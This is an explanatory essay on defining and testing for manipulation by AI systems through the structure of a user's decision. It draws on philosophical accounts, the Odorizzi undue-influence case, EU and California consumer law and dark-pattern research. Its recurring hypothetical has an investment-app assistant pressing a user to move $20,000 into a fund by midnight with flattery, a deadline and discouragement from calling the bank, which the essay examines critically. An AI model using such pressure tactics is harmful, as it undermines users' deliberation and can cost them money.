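# Defining AI manipulation by how it constrains the user's decision

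## What manipulation means and what a test for it can examine

Manipulation is influence that gets a person to believe or do something by getting around or weakening their reasoning. Philosophers dispute nearly every part of that definition, and the dispute matters in practice now that people take advice from AI systems. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons why persuasion by such systems carries a new kind of risk. The system can adjust its approach to the user's replies. A long conversation lets influence build up in steps too small to notice. There are also far too many conversations for humans to review.

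Suppose an assistant in an investment app urges a user to move $20,000 from a bank savings account into a fund by midnight. It says that the fund has earned more than the savings account over the past five years and is waiving its joining fee for anyone who signs up by midnight. Its tone is friendly, and it praises the user for having saved so much. When the user mentions ringing the bank in the morning, the assistant suggests not bothering them, since the bank has no say over the fund's terms. Moving the savings is the pressed action, the specific act the system pushes the user toward. Everything the assistant says is true, and it makes no threats. Whether it has manipulated the user depends on how manipulation is defined.

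### Persuasion, coercion, deception and nudging

Rational persuasion offers a person facts and reasons and leaves them free to weigh both. The assistant would be doing this if it only set out the fund's fees and worst years next to the savings rate. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) add in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* that rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence survives the person's own scrutiny.

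Coercion works by force or the threat of it. In *Manipulation* (2025), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives the example of a thief who says "your money or your life," and he extends the term to an employer who threatens to fire anyone who will not work Saturdays. Coercion is usually open, because a threat works only if the person threatened understands it.

Deception means intentionally causing a false belief, and it does not require a false statement. Sunstein's example is an airline ticket sold for "just $199" without mentioning the fees that bring the total to $299.

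Nudging changes how a choice is laid out while leaving every option open, as when a city makes clean energy the default and lets customers opt out.

The borders between these are disputed, and nudging is the hardest to classify. *The Ethics of Manipulation*, the philosopher Robert Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018, substantially revised March 2026), describes a surgeon who knows that patients are more likely to agree to an operation if told it has a 90% survival rate than if told it has a 10% fatality rate, though the two figures state the same fact. Choosing the figure that gets the patient to agree could be seen as manipulative. Defenders of nudges point out that the surgeon has to put the figure one way or the other. Noggle answers that passengers in a crowded subway car cannot help bumping into each other, but that does not excuse a man who deliberately bumps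 a rival out of the door to make him late for a job interview. Some influence on a decision may be unavoidable, but choosing it to get a particular result is still open to criticism.

### The main philosophical accounts

Noggle's entry tests the rival definitions against ten tactics that a man called Irving might use on a woman called Tonya when argument has failed. He might exaggerate, sulk, nag her, make her feel guilty, or get her to doubt her own judgement. A good definition should cover most of these tactics but exclude ordinary decent influence, and that has proved difficult.

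One old idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this covers hypnosis and the popular picture of subliminal advertising but none of Irving's tactics, since Tonya keeps reasoning throughout. If the idea is stretched to cover any influence that is not rational, it includes far too much, such as frightening pictures on cigarette packets or wearing a suit to an interview. Later writers such as Jason Hanna and Massimo Renzo have therefore said that manipulation makes deliberation worse, or interferes with a person's efforts to respond to their reasons, without stopping them from reasoning. Sunstein proposed a similar definition in 2016, on which influence is manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage a person's capacity to reflect and deliberate. The word "sufficiently" leaves open how much deliberation one person owes another. In the 2025 book, Sunstein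 offers two quite different accounts and doubts that any single definition will cover every case.

The best-known view in debates about online influence is that manipulation is hidden influence. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum hold that manipulators influence people in ways their targets are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This view explains why victims feel like puppets when they find out. It also clearly separates manipulation from coercion, which happens in the open.

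Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues that manipulation need not be hidden. He borrows a case from Anne Barnhill in which a father keeps telling his adult daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she takes a trip to New York. She feels guilty and cancels. The guilt trip can work even if it is obvious to her. In another of his cases, an online marketing expert turns thirty and sees advertisements for baby products everywhere. She knows exactly why she is seeing them, but still begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

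Klenk also argues that the hidden-influence view makes manipulation depend on the target's alertness, or on luck. If a car salesman plays on a buyer's pride by mentioning what the buyer's colleagues will think, and the buyer sees through it, the view implies that no manipulation took place, even though the salesman would have done the same to a buyer who fell for it. Klenk thinks the view also pushes policy the wrong way, toward teaching the public to spot tricks when the people using them should change. A defender can reply that open pressure is either irresistible, and so coercion, or resistible, in which case the person has acted on a bad reason. This reply is consistent, but it implies that nobody manipulated the daughter, which few people who have been guilt-tripped will want to say.

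The trickery account broadens the idea of deception, which is giving someone a false belief. Noggle proposed in *Manipulative Actions* (1996) that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. Beliefs should be true, emotions should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters most for the choice. Iago manipulates Othello in all of these ways. Supporters disagree about whether the mental state must be faulty in fact or by the manipulator's own standards, and the second version is awkward to apply to a machine. The larger difficulty is that nagging can seem manipulative even though it tricks nobody, as when a teenager asks for a phone forty times.

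The pressure account of manipulation fits nagging most naturally. It places manipulation between rational persuasion, which exerts no pressure, and coercion, which exerts the most. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave the standard case in 1986. A doctor makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug, and the patient, unconvinced but intimidated, takes it to stay on good terms with him. The patient could have refused, but refusing would have been awkward and difficult. Most writers who hold this account claim only that non-coercive pressure is one way to manipulate, and they allow that trickery may be another.

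That leaves two apparently different things under one name. Joel Rudinow accepted this in 1978 and defined manipulation as deception or playing on a supposed weakness. Noggle has since tried to unify them. In his 2025 book he argues that all manipulation works by getting people to make mistakes, with trickery producing a faulty mental state and pressure producing a choice against the person's own better judgement. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen disagrees, and treats manipulation as a loose cluster of features with no strict definition. De Marco and Davies, in *Journal of Practical Ethics new content alert*, announced a debate between Noggle and Cohen for September 2026, with four more philosophers to comment in an issue planned for March 2027.

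Klenk's own definition depends on the manipulator's attitude. He counts someone as a manipulator if they aim to get another person to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and do not care whether that method shows the person any reasons they have for doing it. The salesman who sincerely believes that the buyer has good reasons to want the car is still manipulating if he would have used the line about colleagues whether or not it showed the buyer those reasons. Under this definition, many parents and many designers of nudges are manipulators. Klenk accepts that because he does not think manipulation is always wrong.

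Almost all these accounts allow manipulation by true statements. Even Robert Goodin's older view, which holds that manipulation is always deceptive, leaves room for it, since the $199 ticket deceives with a true price. The accounts differ on what else manipulation requires, so they judge the savings example differently. On the hidden-influence view, it is hard to call the assistant manipulative unless it is concealing something, such as a commission, because the user can see both the deadline and the urging. On the pressure account, the midnight limit and the repeated encouragement count against the assistant if they make it hard to say no. On the trickery account, it matters whether the user's alarm is in proportion. A real fee waiver deserves some attention, but not so much that the user forgets to ask whether the fund suits them at all. For Klenk, it matters whether the assistant brought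 up midnight because the waiver was a reason worth knowing about or because deadlines get people to move money.

### Process harm and outcome harm

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish process harm, which lies in how someone influences a person, from outcome harm, which follows if the influence works. Either can occur without the other. An AI system that uses sound arguments to persuade someone to eat more healthily does no process harm, yet the person may go on to develop an eating disorder. Akbulut and colleagues hold that manipulation always does process harm, because it tries to subvert a person's own deliberation, while outcome harm depends on whether the attempt succeeds and whether the result is bad for the person. On this view, if the assistant manipulated the user, it did process harm even if the fund does well and the user ends the year $900 better off.

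Defining manipulation by how it constrains the user's decision makes it easier to test for, because outcomes are hard to judge from a conversation. Advice to count calories may help one user and endanger another who is already underweight. Testers can examine the system's conduct before anyone is harmed, and even before a company releases the model. The EU's AI Act instead ties its rule to outcomes, banning manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

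Not everyone accepts that the process is always harmful. Cohen, in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, argues that no wrong-making feature, whether deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case. In his book, he gives the example of small manipulations that put a nervous guest at ease. More philosophers take a middle position, that manipulation counts against an act but other considerations can outweigh it. On this view, an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is has done the right thing, though getting the answer honestly would have been better. The disagreement matters less than it seems to for an assistant recommending a fund, because Cohen's harmless cases ease social friction, and pressing a user to invest by midnight does not.

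### Truth, tone and decision structure

A definition can appeal to anything that makes an act manipulative, but a test has to use something an observer can find out. That rules out much of the philosophy, at least as a first step. Hiddenness is difficult to establish because a transcript does not record what the user failed to notice. Intent is even harder to establish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a hypothetical algorithm that tries out different messages and keeps whichever ones raise purchases or votes. It may well end up with methods that we would call manipulation in a human, though no one chose them for being manipulative. One could respond that manipulation needs no intent, that machines never manipulate, that they do so only in a looser sense, or that the designers are at fault for taking too little care. Each answer has its defenders, but none gives an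 observer much to look for in a conversation.

A test can still examine three things in a conversation. One is whether what the system said is true. Checking this would catch an invented deadline, and a more careful check of the impression the words leave would also catch the $199 ticket. Neither would catch the savings example.

A test could also examine tone. Threats and insults are easy to recognise, but a tone test would miss the father in Barnhill's case, who says nothing harsher than that he and his wife will worry. It would also flag a doctor who says bluntly "go to hospital tonight", although that doctor has manipulated no one.

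The last is the decision structure, meaning the conditions under which the person decides: the time, the options, the ease of refusing, and the access to outside checks. The savings example looks less innocent here. The user has until midnight and can choose only this fund or nothing. Refusing means giving up the waiver and turning down a friendly adviser. The conversation no longer mentions the bank, the one outside party the user thought of asking. A structural test would judge influence by these conditions rather than by the truth or tone of the words. Parts of the law already work somewhat like this. Rules on dark patterns cover interface designs that steer users by trickery, pressure or obstruction, and the doctrine of undue influence lets a court undo an agreement obtained by excessive pressure on a vulnerable person.

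Calling this a test for manipulation faces a serious philosophical objection. Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation, unlike coercion, does not interfere with a person's options but corrupts the way they decide. Claudia Mills likewise uses the word only for tampering with someone's inner states, not for changing their outward situation. If they are right, a test based on deadlines and exits examines the wrong thing.

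Noggle doubts that the distinction is so clear. When Irving threatens to end the friendship, he changes Tonya's situation, because she can no longer do as she likes and keep her friend, but he also works very directly on her feelings. The suggestion about the bank is also mixed. It removes no option, since the phone still works, but it makes the user less likely to use it.

Manipulation by AI systems might be detectable from its effects on the structure of the user's decision even if it shouldn't be defined by them. For example, setting a midnight deadline and discouraging a phone call might be good evidence of manipulation without being what makes something manipulation.

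## Legal and design standards that find pressure without finding a lie

Courts have long treated the conditions of a decision as evidence of whether the person made it freely. In *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966), the California Court of Appeal ruled out force, fraud and misunderstanding but still let a teacher challenge a resignation he had signed. European consumer law and California's rules on dark patterns also cover some pressure that involves no lie.

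### Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District

In 1964, Donald Odorizzi was an elementary school teacher with a contract to return the next year as a permanent employee. On June 10, police arrested him on charges of homosexual activity, then a crime in California. They questioned him, booked him and released him on bail. He had gone 40 hours without sleep when the district superintendent and the school principal came to his apartment.

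According to his complaint, the two officials said they had his best interests at heart and that he should take their advice and resign immediately. They told him there was no time to consult a lawyer. They said that if he refused, the district would suspend him, dismiss him and publicize the case, but if he resigned at once, it would keep the matter quiet and he could still find teaching work elsewhere. He signed on June 11. The criminal case was dismissed in July, and in September he asked for his job back, but the district refused.

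Odorizzi sued to undo the resignation, and the trial court threw out his complaint without hearing evidence. The appeal court therefore had to assume his account was true and decide whether the law gave him any way to win. It considered each of his grounds separately.

The duress claim failed because California law defined duress as unlawfully confining a person, their relatives or their property. The claim of menace, meaning a threat of duress or injury, failed because the threat had to be unlawful. The officials had threatened only to start dismissal proceedings, which they had a right and even a duty to do.

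Fraud requires a false statement that the speaker knows is false and intends the listener to rely on, and the listener must reasonably rely on it and suffer damage. Odorizzi's fraud claim failed because he alleged misrepresentation but not knowledge, intent or reasonable reliance. He also alleged constructive fraud, which covers breaches of duty by someone in a position of trust. The court said that an employer does not hold such a position merely by being an employer, especially when negotiating an employee's departure.

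The argument of mistake failed because both sides knew the facts. They had guessed wrong about what would happen next, which the law does not count as a mistake.

The undue influence claim survived. The court described undue influence as persuasion that "overcomes the will without convincing the judgment" and held that "misrepresentations of law or fact are not essential to the charge," because a person's will can give way without them. Odorizzi also did not have to show a relationship of trust if the officials had taken unfair advantage of his weakness or distress.

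The court then listed seven signs that usually accompany excessive persuasion. They fall into four groups, and Odorizzi's complaint described something in each.

| Condition | The court's signs | Odorizzi's account |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Discussing the matter at an unusual or inappropriate time; insisting on finishing at once; stressing the bad consequences of delay | The day after his arrest, without sleep; resign now or face dismissal and publicity |
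| Place | Completing the transaction in an unusual place | His own apartment |
| People | Several persuaders against one person | The superintendent and the principal |
| Advice | No outside adviser on the weaker side; statements that there is no time to consult financial advisers or attorneys | No adviser mentioned; "no time" for a lawyer |

The court said that persuasion may be excessive when "a number" of these signs occur together, but not how many were enough. It gave older cases as examples. In one, from Michigan in 1934, a real estate broker came to a landowner's house with four other people at one in the morning. He told her that the sale of land for an airport would fall through unless she signed his commission agreement then and there. In another, four relatives of a man who had been shot dead approached his pregnant widow a day or two after the funeral and got her to sign over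 her share of his estate. The judges asked why the relatives had hurried with business that could have waited for weeks. Nobody offered a reason, so the judges inferred that the relatives had chosen the moment because she was in no state to resist.

The two requirements are excessive pressure and a susceptible person. The person's weakness does not have to be permanent or disabling, and the court accepted that age, illness or emotional anguish could be enough. It also allowed one requirement to make up for the other, so ordinary pressure on a weakened person and extraordinary pressure on a healthy one can both be unfair.

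The user's claim in the savings example would probably fail on the second requirement. Some of the signs are present, since the assistant set a midnight deadline and discouraged a call to the bank. But nothing suggests that the user was exhausted, ill or grieving, and the pressure was not extraordinary. The claim would be stronger if the user had mentioned coming home from a spouse's funeral that afternoon.

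The most useful passage in the opinion describes how the officials could have behaved. The superintendent could have waited a day or two and called Odorizzi into his office during business hours. He could have shown Odorizzi the relevant law, explained that the district planned to file charges, mentioned resignation as an alternative, and told him to consult anyone he liked and return the next day with an answer. The court thought it "extremely unlikely" that anyone could then have complained of excessive pressure. Odorizzi would still have had to choose between resigning and fighting dismissal, but at a different time and place, with fewer people pressing him and a chance to get advice.

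However, *Odorizzi* may have involved a falsehood as well as pressure. The officials' claim that there was no time to consult a lawyer looks doubtful, given the court's view that they could have let Odorizzi think overnight. The court did not have to decide whether the claim was false, since it counted as a sign of undue influence either way. The court held only that Odorizzi's story, if true, could justify undoing the resignation, and expressed no opinion on whether he should win.

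The court treated these signs as evidence of undue influence, not as its definition. The wrong was still that the officials had overborne Odorizzi's will. Someone who shares Joseph Raz's view that manipulation corrupts the way a person decides could therefore accept the court's list.

### Misleading and aggressive practices in European law

The European Union's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits two main kinds of business practice toward consumers. The first is misleading practices, which distort what consumers believe. This ban covers even factually correct information if its presentation is likely to deceive, so the "just $199" airline ticket could fall under it even though the price is accurate.

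Aggressive practices come under Articles 8 and 9. A practice is aggressive if it uses harassment, coercion or undue influence and has two effects, or is likely to have them. It must significantly impair the average consumer's freedom of choice or conduct, and it must lead the consumer to a decision about a product that they would not otherwise have made. In judging whether a trader has used such methods, authorities must consider:

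- the timing, location, nature or persistence of the practice
- threatening or abusive language or behaviour
- whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement
- onerous or disproportionate barriers to using contractual rights, such as cancelling or switching to a competitor
- threats to take action that the trader cannot legally take

A trader can do most of these things without saying anything untrue. The Max Planck Encyclopedia of European Private Law entry *Commercial Practices, Aggressive* distinguishes rules against misleading practices, which protect the basis of a consumer's choice, from rules against aggressive practices, which protect the freedom to choose. It also relates the rules against aggressive practices to the parts of contract law that let people escape agreements made under threat or undue influence.

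Article 9 and the *Odorizzi* list both include time, place and the exploitation of distress. The European list adds persistence and barriers to leaving, which matter more for a subscription than for a resignation letter, but it does not mention outside advisers. A trader who talks a customer out of ringing a relative might still break the rule, but an authority would have to bring the conduct under a broader heading, such as the nature of the practice.

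The standards also differ in whose reaction counts. The California court considered Odorizzi himself, after his arrest and two days without proper rest. The Directive normally uses the average consumer, except for groups who are especially vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, if the trader could reasonably have foreseen the effect on them. An average-consumer standard is easier to apply to a script or website that thousands of people will see. It may be less suitable for a chatbot that adapts to each user, because the average person may never see the message that worked on one lonely or frightened user.

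The Directive requires member states to give courts or regulators the power to stop an unfair practice without proof of actual loss, intention or negligence. An authority can therefore act against a process harm before any outcome harm has occurred, but it must still show that the practice was at least likely to change consumers' decisions.

The 31 practices in Annex I require no such showing because the Directive treats them as unfair in all circumstances. Eight of them are aggressive, including ignoring a consumer's request to leave their home, making persistent unwanted phone calls, and telling a consumer that the seller's job or livelihood depends on the sale. The last ban applies even if the seller really will lose his job. Telling the customer this makes them responsible for his income, so it is harder for them to say no. On the pressure account of manipulation, that could be manipulative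 in the same way as the father's guilt trip about New York.

Point 7 of Annex I also bans traders from seeking an immediate decision by falsely stating that a product, or particular terms, will be available only for a very limited time. The stated reason is structural, since the trader deprives consumers of enough time or opportunity to make an informed choice. But the ban is listed among the misleading practices and applies only if the time limit is false. A true deadline can leave a consumer just as little time, but it is not on the list. To act against the midnight deadline in the savings example, an authority would have to use the general rule on aggressive practices and show that the timing significantly impaired the user's freedom of choice.

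### California's definition of a dark pattern

California's privacy law goes further in not requiring a lie. It defines a dark pattern as any interface whose design substantially undermines "user autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice." The definition, which the California Privacy Protection Agency quotes in *Avoiding Dark Patterns* (2024), does not mention fraud, deception or false statements. If a business gets someone's agreement through a dark pattern, the agreement does not count as consent. The legislature adopted the same definition in a 2025 law on large social media platforms, section 3273.90 of the Civil Code.

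Under the regulations that the California Privacy Protection Agency (2026) has applied since January 1, 2026, a company's intent is a factor in whether its interface is a dark pattern, but it is not decisive. An interface that impairs users' choice is still a dark pattern if the company did not intend that effect but knows about it and leaves the interface in place. This avoids one of the problems with applying intent-based definitions to AI, because an operator can learn what an algorithm's messages do to users even if nobody meant the algorithm to manipulate anyone.

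Some of the Agency's examples contain no false statements. One is a request to sell personal information that offers only "Yes" and "Ask me later." Users can postpone the decision but cannot refuse, and "Ask me later" implies that the company will ask again. Another is a banner that offers "Accept All" next to "More Information," so that agreeing takes one click and refusing takes several. The Agency would allow a banner that offers "Accept All" next to "Decline All."

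The regulations treat urgency differently. Their example is a countdown clock beside a request for consent, warning that time is running out to receive a discount. The clock is misleading under the regulations if the discount is not limited by time or availability, so the deadline has to be false, as in the European blacklist. Someone could argue that a genuine countdown also impairs a user's ability to choose and so falls under the general definition, but the regulations include no example of one.

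These rules are also narrow, governing only how businesses obtain consent to use personal information and handle privacy requests. They would not cover the advice to move $20,000 into a fund, though they could apply if the investment app pressed the user to share bank records.

### How the dark-pattern taxonomies treat deception

Designers catalogued these interfaces before legislators defined them. Harry Brignull, a designer and researcher, coined the term "dark pattern" in 2010 and described dark patterns as "tricks used in websites and apps" that make people buy or sign up for things they did not mean to. Legal scholars still rely heavily on his definition, which *Mapping the Scholarship of Dark Pattern Regulation* (2024), a systematic review, found to be the most frequently cited. Half of the papers in the review did not engage with taxonomies of dark patterns and tended to treat them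 as a single phenomenon, which makes it easy to assume that all of them are tricks.

Brignull's list of dark patterns suggests that a design can pressure users without deceiving them. It includes confirmshaming, which means wording the refusal so that the user feels ashamed to choose it. For example, a shop might offer a discount in exchange for an email address and label the other button "No thanks, I hate saving money." Users can see exactly what the shop is doing, but the label makes refusing more unpleasant.

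Gray, Kou and colleagues (2018), in *The Dark (Patterns) Side of UX Design*, analysed 118 examples that design practitioners had identified and sorted them into five strategies:

- nagging, which means interrupting the user persistently
- obstruction, which means making a process harder than it needs to be in order to put people off
- sneaking, which means hiding or delaying relevant information
- interface interference, which means giving some actions more prominence than others
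- forced action, which means requiring users to do something before they can get access

Only sneaking requires concealment by definition. The standard example of obstruction is the "roach motel," a service that is easy to join and hard to leave. *The dark side of UX Design*, the website of the research group UXP2, lists it as a subtype of obstruction. A company can run a roach motel while accurately describing every step of the cancellation process.

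*Dark Patterns at Scale* (Mathur, Acar and colleagues, 2019) was the first large measurement of dark patterns. The researchers built a program that visited about 11,000 popular shopping sites, put products in the cart and went as far as checkout. They grouped the text it collected and searched the groups for dark patterns. They found 1,818 instances on 1,254 sites, about 11% of those visited, and sorted them into 15 types. The true number was probably higher, because the program did not look for patterns that rely on colour or layout.

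They then rated each type on whether it places unequal burdens on the options, hides its influence from users, creates false beliefs, hides or delays information, or restricts the available choices. They classed confirmshaming, which they found 169 times, as unequal and services that were hard to cancel as restrictive, but neither as deceptive.

The study also gives some support to the older emphasis on trickery. Mathur and colleagues concluded that most of the patterns they found were covert, deceptive and information-hiding. They confirmed deceptive behaviour in 234 instances, about 13% of the total, but they looked for it mainly in patterns whose contents changed over time, so some of the other 87% may also have been deceptive.

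Checking for deception took considerable work. To find out whether countdown timers were genuine, the program returned to the sites every four hours for five days. Of the 393 timers, 157 were false, either because they restarted with the same offer or because the offer continued after time ran out. A single visit would not have revealed this, whereas an observer can recognise a shaming button or a missing "No" option straight away. Looking at the structure of a choice would have the same practical advantage for someone reading a chat transcript who cannot check the adviser's claims.

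Mathur, Mayer and Kshirsagar (2021), in *What Makes a Dark Pattern... Dark?*, looked for what dark patterns have in common. They found no consistent definition in the literature, but they found related themes and sorted them into two groups. Some designs change the set of choices by making certain options harder to choose, removing options, treating some users worse than others, or hiding how the influence works. Others change the information users have by creating false beliefs or by concealing or delaying facts. The first group is close to what this reference calls the decision structure and the second is close to deception, though they overlap somewhat, since hiding how an influence works could also count as withholding information.

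They doubted that a more precise definition would unify the field, because definitions diverge as soon as they become specific. They compared dark patterns to privacy, which the legal scholar Daniel Solove treats as a family of related concepts. Shlomo Cohen takes a similar view of manipulation as a whole. If they are right, we probably won't find a single feature that makes an interface manipulative, though a list of recognisable types may still be useful.

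*An Ontology of Dark Patterns Knowledge* (Gray, Santos and colleagues, 2024) combined ten existing taxonomies from academics, regulators and Brignull's website. Regulators had sometimes invented new names for patterns that researchers had already described, which made it hard to connect a legal decision with the evidence about a design. Removing the overlaps left 64 types on three levels. Slides from the Dutch consumer regulator (ACM, 2023) give an example from an earlier draft. The general strategy is interface interference, the angle of attack is manipulating the visual arrangement of choices, and the specific means is a false hierarchy, in which one option looks more important than another. Gray and colleagues expected the most specific level to help with detection and the upper levels with legislation.

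None of these taxonomies was designed to separate lies from other kinds of pressure. The legal scholar Lior Strahilevitz did that in slides for the California regulator in March 2022. His *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* divided the main types by how often they involve fraud. The last column below describes what each group does to the user.

| Does it involve fraud? | Dark patterns | Effect on the user |
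|---|---|---|
| Usually | Sneaking items into the cart, hidden information, bait and switch, disguised ads, trick questions, false scarcity, false social proof | Gives a false or incomplete picture of the offer |
| Sometimes | Visual interference, unpopular defaults | Makes one option stand out or selects it in advance |
| Rarely or never | Obstruction, nagging, confirmshaming | Makes refusing slower, more tiresome or more embarrassing |

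Seven of the twelve entries usually involve fraud, so a regulator who looked only for falsehoods would catch many dark patterns but miss the whole bottom row. Strahilevitz argued that leaving out the patterns in that row would harm consumers and contradict the wording of California's statute. His experiments with Jamie Luguri had also convinced him that dark patterns can be potent without being fraudulent.

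The table is a rough guide, and some entries could be classified differently. Trick questions use confusing language, such as a double negative, to get people to choose something they do not want. Strahilevitz puts them among the patterns that usually involve fraud, but Mathur and colleagues in 2019 rated them as never deceptive. A checkbox may accurately state what ticking it will do, but many people will misread it. Whether that counts as deception depends on whether a true sentence can deceive. The classification of obstruction is less debatable, because a six-page cancellation form can wear people down even if they understand it.

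### The symmetry principle

Strahilevitz also proposed a way to recognise dark patterns that involve no lie. Under his symmetry principle, refusing should be as easy as accepting. A company that asks "Are you sure?" whenever someone declines a service would have to ask everyone who accepts the same question. If the company thinks a second question would annoy willing customers and cost it sales, it probably knows that the question also annoys people who decline and leads some of them to give in.

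The principle was already part of some official rules. California required that opting out of the sale of personal information take no more steps than opting back in. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission said that cancelling a subscription should be at least as easy as starting it. Under California's current regulations, the option that protects privacy may be easier than the alternative, but it must not be longer, harder or more time-consuming.

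The main advantage of symmetry is that a reviewer can often check it by counting steps. If "yes" takes one click and "no" takes six, the reviewer can see the imbalance without deciding whether the user's will gave way or what the designer intended. The principle also applies to conversation. If the investment assistant accepts a "yes" at once but answers every "no" with another reason to join the fund, it treats the two answers unequally.

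Strahilevitz allowed exceptions to the principle that designs should be symmetrical. He thought it acceptable to obstruct options that few consumers would prefer, and to give less prominence to information that few would find relevant. For example, a photo service may reasonably ask users to confirm that they want to delete ten years of pictures, but not that they want to keep them. These exceptions are sensible, but they make the principle harder to apply, because a reviewer has to know what most people want, and a company will be tempted to say that hardly anyone wants to cancel. They also make choices harder for people with unusual preferences, who may have good reasons for them.

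Equal effort does not guarantee a free decision either. A screen could show identical "Accept" and "Decline" buttons and give the user ten seconds to choose. Neither option would be harder to select, but the user would have little time to think. Odorizzi could have said "no" as quickly as he signed the letter. Refusing was difficult because he had to decide at once, while exhausted, without a lawyer and with two superiors in his apartment. Symmetry is a good test for obstruction, but it does not measure time pressure or access to advice.

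### Whether these tests are too vague

A business that wants to obey the law can usually find out whether its statements are true. It is harder to know whether four of the seven signs in *Odorizzi* are too many, or when an effect on autonomy becomes substantial. In *Regulating Dark Patterns*, Brenncke (2023) notes that dark patterns often fall in a grey zone between legitimate persuasion and clearly illegitimate methods such as coercion, and that the meaning of autonomy remains hard to pin down. If the rule is too vague, a salesperson may be afraid to mention a real deadline, and a judge may condemn any persuasion they dislike.

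The *Odorizzi* court knew that undue influence could become an excuse for escaping bad bargains, so it gave two examples of buyers who could not cancel their purchases on that ground. One is a woman who buys a dress on impulse after a saleswoman has used all her wiles, and regrets it when her best friend sees it. The other is a man who buys desert land because the seller has talked glowingly about it becoming the next Palm Springs. Many cases between these examples and the story of the fair resignation remain uncertain, but the examples and the story still offer practical guidance. A school district unsure how much pressure is too much can hold the meeting in the office, suggest a lawyer and wait until the next day.

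A regulator who targets deception instead of pressure avoids some difficult judgements but has to make others. To prove fraud in California, Odorizzi would have had to show what the officials knew and intended, and that it was reasonable to rely on them. Under the European rule on misleading practices, even a true statement can be misleading if it is likely to deceive an average consumer, who is an imaginary person.

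There is a little evidence that trained people can agree when identifying dark patterns. In the 2019 shopping study, two researchers checked a sample of 200 groups of website text for dark patterns. Their agreement was a respectable 0.74 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But they had worked out a shared understanding of dark patterns beforehand, and a line of text on a shopping site is much easier to judge than an hour's conversation.

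Legislators have dealt with vagueness mainly by combining general standards with specific examples. The European Directive uses a blacklist for clear cases and Articles 8 and 9 for the rest. California supplements its broad definition with examples of buttons and banners that the regulator has already judged. A company can still be unsure about a new design, but it cannot reasonably claim to be unsure about offering a choice between "Yes" and "Ask me later."

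Brenncke draws the boundary more tightly. He divides violations of autonomy into six categories, including deception, getting people to enter contracts without reflection, and adding friction that works against them. He also limits the term "dark pattern" to designs that exploit biases, meaning predictable departures from rational choice. This makes the concept clearer, but it excludes coercive designs that close off an option, because even a perfectly rational consumer would have to respond to those. That would be a serious omission from a test of decision structure, since removing the option to refuse constrains a decision about as directly as possible.

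How vague a standard can be also depends on the consequences of a finding. Odorizzi was asking a court to undo his resignation, and a wrong decision in his favour would have harmed the district somewhat but would not have convicted anyone of a crime. A standard that carries a large fine should give clearer warning. The individual signs in his case are fairly precise. For example, whether the officials told him there was no time to see a lawyer is a yes-or-no question. It is harder to decide how much the signs amount to together, and the court left that to a trial, where a judge could hear from the people who had been in the apartment.

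## Urgency and false deadlines

Several of the signs of undue influence in *Odorizzi* concern timing. Urgency, or pressure to act before a deadline, is also fairly easy to find in a conversation, because a deadline can only hurry someone who has heard about it. This makes urgency a natural item for a structural test. However, the experimental evidence that deadlines change people's choices is mixed, and in one large experiment a countdown made no measurable difference.

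### How a deadline can change a choice

If left alone, the user in the savings example might take a week to decide whether to move $20,000. They could read the fund's documents, compare the fund with two or three others, ask the bank about a better rate, and work out whether they will need the money next year.

A user who has until midnight to invest in a fund will do less research. If four hours remain, they may read the assistant's summary and skip the documents. They also compare fewer options because they don't have time to find another fund, so they decide only whether to invest in this one instead of choosing among many places to keep the money.

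The user then gives more weight to the information still in view. They have just read about five good years and a fee waiver. The fund's worst year and its withdrawal charges are in a document they have not opened, so neither affects the decision. John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson observed something similar in experiments on choosing between gambles, published in 1988. Under moderate time pressure, participants worked faster and looked at a narrower range of information. Under severe pressure, they also changed how they compared the options.

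The deadline also makes waiting feel like a loss. Before the assistant mentioned midnight, the user saw no downside to leaving the money in the bank. Now waiting means giving up the waiver. In *Dark patterns in online shopping*, Sin, Harris and colleagues (2022) describe a shopper who sees a low-supply warning beside a pair of shoes and dreads that they will sell out while she works out whether she can afford them. She feels this pressure even though the warning has no bearing on whether she needs shoes.

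Hurrying is sometimes sensible. Someone with four hours to decide should search less than someone with a week, and a deadline can get people to do things they have been putting off, such as filing a tax return. Whether a deadline distorts a decision depends partly on whether it justifies hurrying.

### Real, invented and exaggerated deadlines

A real deadline will pass whatever the adviser says about it. A flight leaves at a set time, and a person with symptoms of a stroke needs treatment within hours. Telling someone about such a deadline gives them a reason to act quickly, and keeping quiet would usually be worse.

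An invented deadline gives the user no real reason to hurry. If a fund will also waive its joining fee tomorrow, the user doesn't need to decide tonight to avoid the fee. Mathur and colleagues found that many of the countdown timers they checked on shopping sites showed invented deadlines like this.

An exaggerated deadline uses a real date but overstates the consequences of missing it. Suppose a fund is waiving its $40 joining fee until midnight but will still be open in the morning. If the assistant calls tonight the user's "last chance", it is rushing a $20,000 decision over a $40 fee. With another week to search, the user might find a similar fund that charges half a percentage point less a year. That would save about $100 in the first year alone, which is more than the waiver would save.

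Checking whether the assistant's statements are true would catch the invented deadline and probably the exaggerated one, but not a real deadline that the company set purely to hurry people. The fund's managers could end the waiver at midnight, as promised, and start another promotion on Monday. Neither the European blacklist nor California's countdown example would cover this, because the time limit is genuine.

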